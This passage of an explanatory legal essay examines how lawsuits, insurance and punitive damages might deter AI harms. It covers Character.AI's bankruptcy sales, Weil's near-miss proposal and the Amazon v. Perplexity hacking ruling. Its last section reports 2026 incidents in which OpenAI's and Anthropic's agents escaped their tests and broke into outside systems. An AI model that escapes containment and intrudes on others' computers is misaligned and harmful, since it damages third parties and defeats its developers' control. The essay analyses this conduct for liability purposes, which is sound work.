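A different buyer wants the app itself. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on November 13, and a day later Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid. The company tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made it name the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale because the data included users' intimate conversations. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

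The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports that the bid for the app had risen to more than $32 million in cash and other consideration by the end of the auction in December, and that the buyer would not receive any accounts of users under 18. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

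The two bids total about $52 million. If the company's liabilities are near the top of its estimate, that would cover roughly half of them, before bankruptcy costs. People with injury claims usually are paid after secured lenders and the lawyers who run the case. The filing automatically pauses private suits against the company. State enforcement can generally continue, but a state that wins money has to wait with the other creditors.

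A company can shed only some of its liability this way. The buyer of the app will be liable for what the chatbots do under its ownership, and past victims sometimes keep their claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let the new General Motors use its bankruptcy sale order to block claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known of the defect and had not told owners that their claims were at stake. Families can also sue a richer company that helped build the product, as Judge Conway allowed in Google's case.

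The threat of liability also changed Character.AI's product. In November 2025, 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death and with several families' suits pending, the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

### An injury, a cause and several years

Negligence and product liability law generally require an actual injury, so a developer that releases a dangerous model owes nothing if nobody is hurt, however much it could afford to pay. Federal courts apply a similar limit under the Constitution. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the error, because the others had faced only a risk that never came true.

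Someone who faces a serious and imminent risk may be able to seek an injunction in federal court before being harmed. State attorneys general can often sue without an injured plaintiff, as Iowa did when it challenged how OpenAI tests its agents. Private plaintiffs, though, usually sue after the harm has happened.

The plaintiff also has to prove causation. Suppose an attacker consulted two chatbots, a textbook and an online forum before releasing a pathogen. His victims would have to show that one particular model probably made the difference, and its developer would argue that he could have relied on the textbook instead. In 1980 California's highest court relaxed this requirement for women harmed by a drug that their mothers had taken in pregnancy. Nobody could tell which company had made the pills, so the court let the women recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the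 market. But AI models, unlike those pills, are not identical. They have different safeguards, so a court would have little reason to make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless competitor's model.

Delay is a problem even when the evidence is good, because the model may be out of use by the time a jury judges it. Delay matters less for a lasting duty, such as testing how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, than for a precaution that suits only one generation of models.

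Judges also learn about the technology mostly from experts hired by the parties. Federal judges screen this testimony for reliability, and they can appoint experts themselves but seldom do. A family suing over a suicide can find a psychiatrist to testify fairly easily. It would have much more trouble finding an independent expert on how a leading developer contains its most capable agents, because most people who know this work for the developers or need their permission to study the models. A regulator could hire such people and keep them for years, but without them it would know no more than a judge.

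### How the threat of a lawsuit can work earlier

Discovery is probably the best answer to the complaint that lawsuits only look backwards. The tobacco suits of the 1990s uncovered tens of millions of pages of internal documents, which regulators and later plaintiffs used for decades. A chatbot case could similarly expose safety tests that a developer had run and ignored. Other developers would then have to assume that a jury might read their tests. Some would test more carefully, but others would write less down, which is Ramakrishnan's worry about liability. Judges also often seal trade secrets, so the public may not see the most useful documents.

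Insurance can make a company pay for the risk of a lawsuit before anyone is hurt. Insurers can charge higher premiums for a dangerous product, and they have a reason to inspect it because they would have to pay the claims. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to check the boilers it covered, at a time when American boilers often exploded.

It is less clear that insurers will do this for AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for AI-related claims in several kinds of business policy. A developer can infer from an exclusion that the risk is hard to price, but the insurer then has no reason to inspect anything. Insurers are even less useful for catastrophes. When civil nuclear power began in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so Congress had to promise up to $500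 million more in a 1957 law that also capped the industry's liability.

A federal judge can also issue a preliminary injunction before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money could not repair, provided that the balance of hardships and the public interest also favour it. A state judge in San Francisco has already used a similar power to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account closed. Such orders work well when an identifiable person is in danger. It would be much harder to persuade a judge to block a model's release on the grounds that it might help some unknown person attack other unknown people.

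Courts can also require more than an industry's usual precautions. In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the captains to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers. The owners argued that tugs did not generally carry them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

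An AI developer therefore can't win a negligence case just by showing that its competitors skip the same test. That matters in an industry where a few companies largely set their own practices. But *The T.J. Hooper* was an easier case than most AI cases will be, because radios were cheap, widely available and well understood. The trial judge had also found that nearly all coastal tugs carried them, so Hand's court may not have gone as far beyond custom as its opinion suggests. The ruling also came more than four years after the barges sank.

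### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the AI developer or destroys the legal system. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that juries award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a much larger disaster.

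Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer would pay almost none of it. Suppose also that the flaw behind this risk has a 20 percent chance of causing a small accident first. If the developer had to pay $500 million in punitive damages after the small accident, its expected payment would also be $100 million, which would give it the right incentive to fix the flaw before release.

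Lawsuits need an injury, but under the proposal a small one is enough. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which is hard because experts on AI risk disagree about it by far more than a factor of ten. If the chance were 0.01 percent, the award should be $50 million. Some catastrophes may also come without a smaller accident first.

The law would have to change as well. States usually allow punitive damages only for something worse than carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard of a danger. The Supreme Court has said that few awards more than nine times the victim's actual damages will satisfy the Constitution. If the small accident in the example caused $2 million in damage, the award would be 250 times that amount. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But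 in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

A developer with $50 million also could not pay a $500 million award, which weakens the deterrent. Weil would therefore require developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance, and would make them strictly liable for some harms. The insurance requirement would probably need a statute, as Shavell's analysis suggests.

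### Agents that broke into other systems

The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped and broke into outside systems are a good test of these arguments. Many of the usual obstacles to a lawsuit are smaller here. The hacked organisations suffered an actual injury, both developers could pay for ordinary damage, and the agents' logs should help establish what caused it. The victims are also more likely than a grieving family to have lawyers and technical staff.

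Finding a law that fits is harder. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which allows criminal charges and lets some victims sue. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on how one part of the act applies to an AI agent. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

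Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

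Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in March. The courts put the injunction on hold during the appeal, so it never took effect, as Ballard Spahr (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit then threw it out. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, while the assistant is a tool. In its view, the user accessed the site, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users into criminals. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. In September the court rejected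 a further request from Amazon.

When an agent escapes from a developer's own test, no customer has given it a task, and the developer's machines presumably contacted the victim's directly. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the developer would be the person who accessed the victim's computers. But the hacking law also requires the access to be intentional, and a developer whose containment failed did not intend a break-in. If the agent is only a tool, its apparent goals can't satisfy that requirement. The law could therefore leave the victim with no one to sue, unless the developer had knowingly let the agent loose on other people's systems.

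The court limited its ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law for the assistant's actions. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes this caution and thinks the court replaced a bad precedent with a better one. Eric Goldman, in comments on the same post, is more worried. He expects courts to look closely at how much each provider helps its users, with an unclear line beyond which the provider becomes responsible, and he predicts inconsistent results and high legal costs.

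The ruling creates mixed incentives for safety. Ropes & Gray advises developers that products are less likely to break the hacking law if the user's device stays the point of contact with other companies' systems. A developer could follow that advice without making its agent any safer. The design may even move the risk to users, who could face claims for breaking a website's terms. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that business customers' contracts may also give them very little recourse against the supplier if an agent goes rogue.

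The hacked organisations' best claim is probably negligence, which requires no intent. They would argue that a careful developer keeps an agent with hacking skills away from the internet, or monitors it closely enough to stop an attack. *The T.J. Hooper* would help them if the developers replied that the whole industry tested agents the same way. Isolating a dangerous program is an old and fairly cheap precaution, although some tests of agents need a live internet connection.

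The main obstacle would be the rule against recovering purely financial losses, which the Senate proposal on rogue agents is meant to avoid. A court might also avoid it by treating corrupted data as damaged property. Even then, the victim would recover roughly what it cost to investigate the break-in and repair its systems. For a developer of that size, this could easily be less than the cost of better containment. Unless a court accepted something like Weil's proposal, the award would also not reflect what a more capable agent could have done with the same access.
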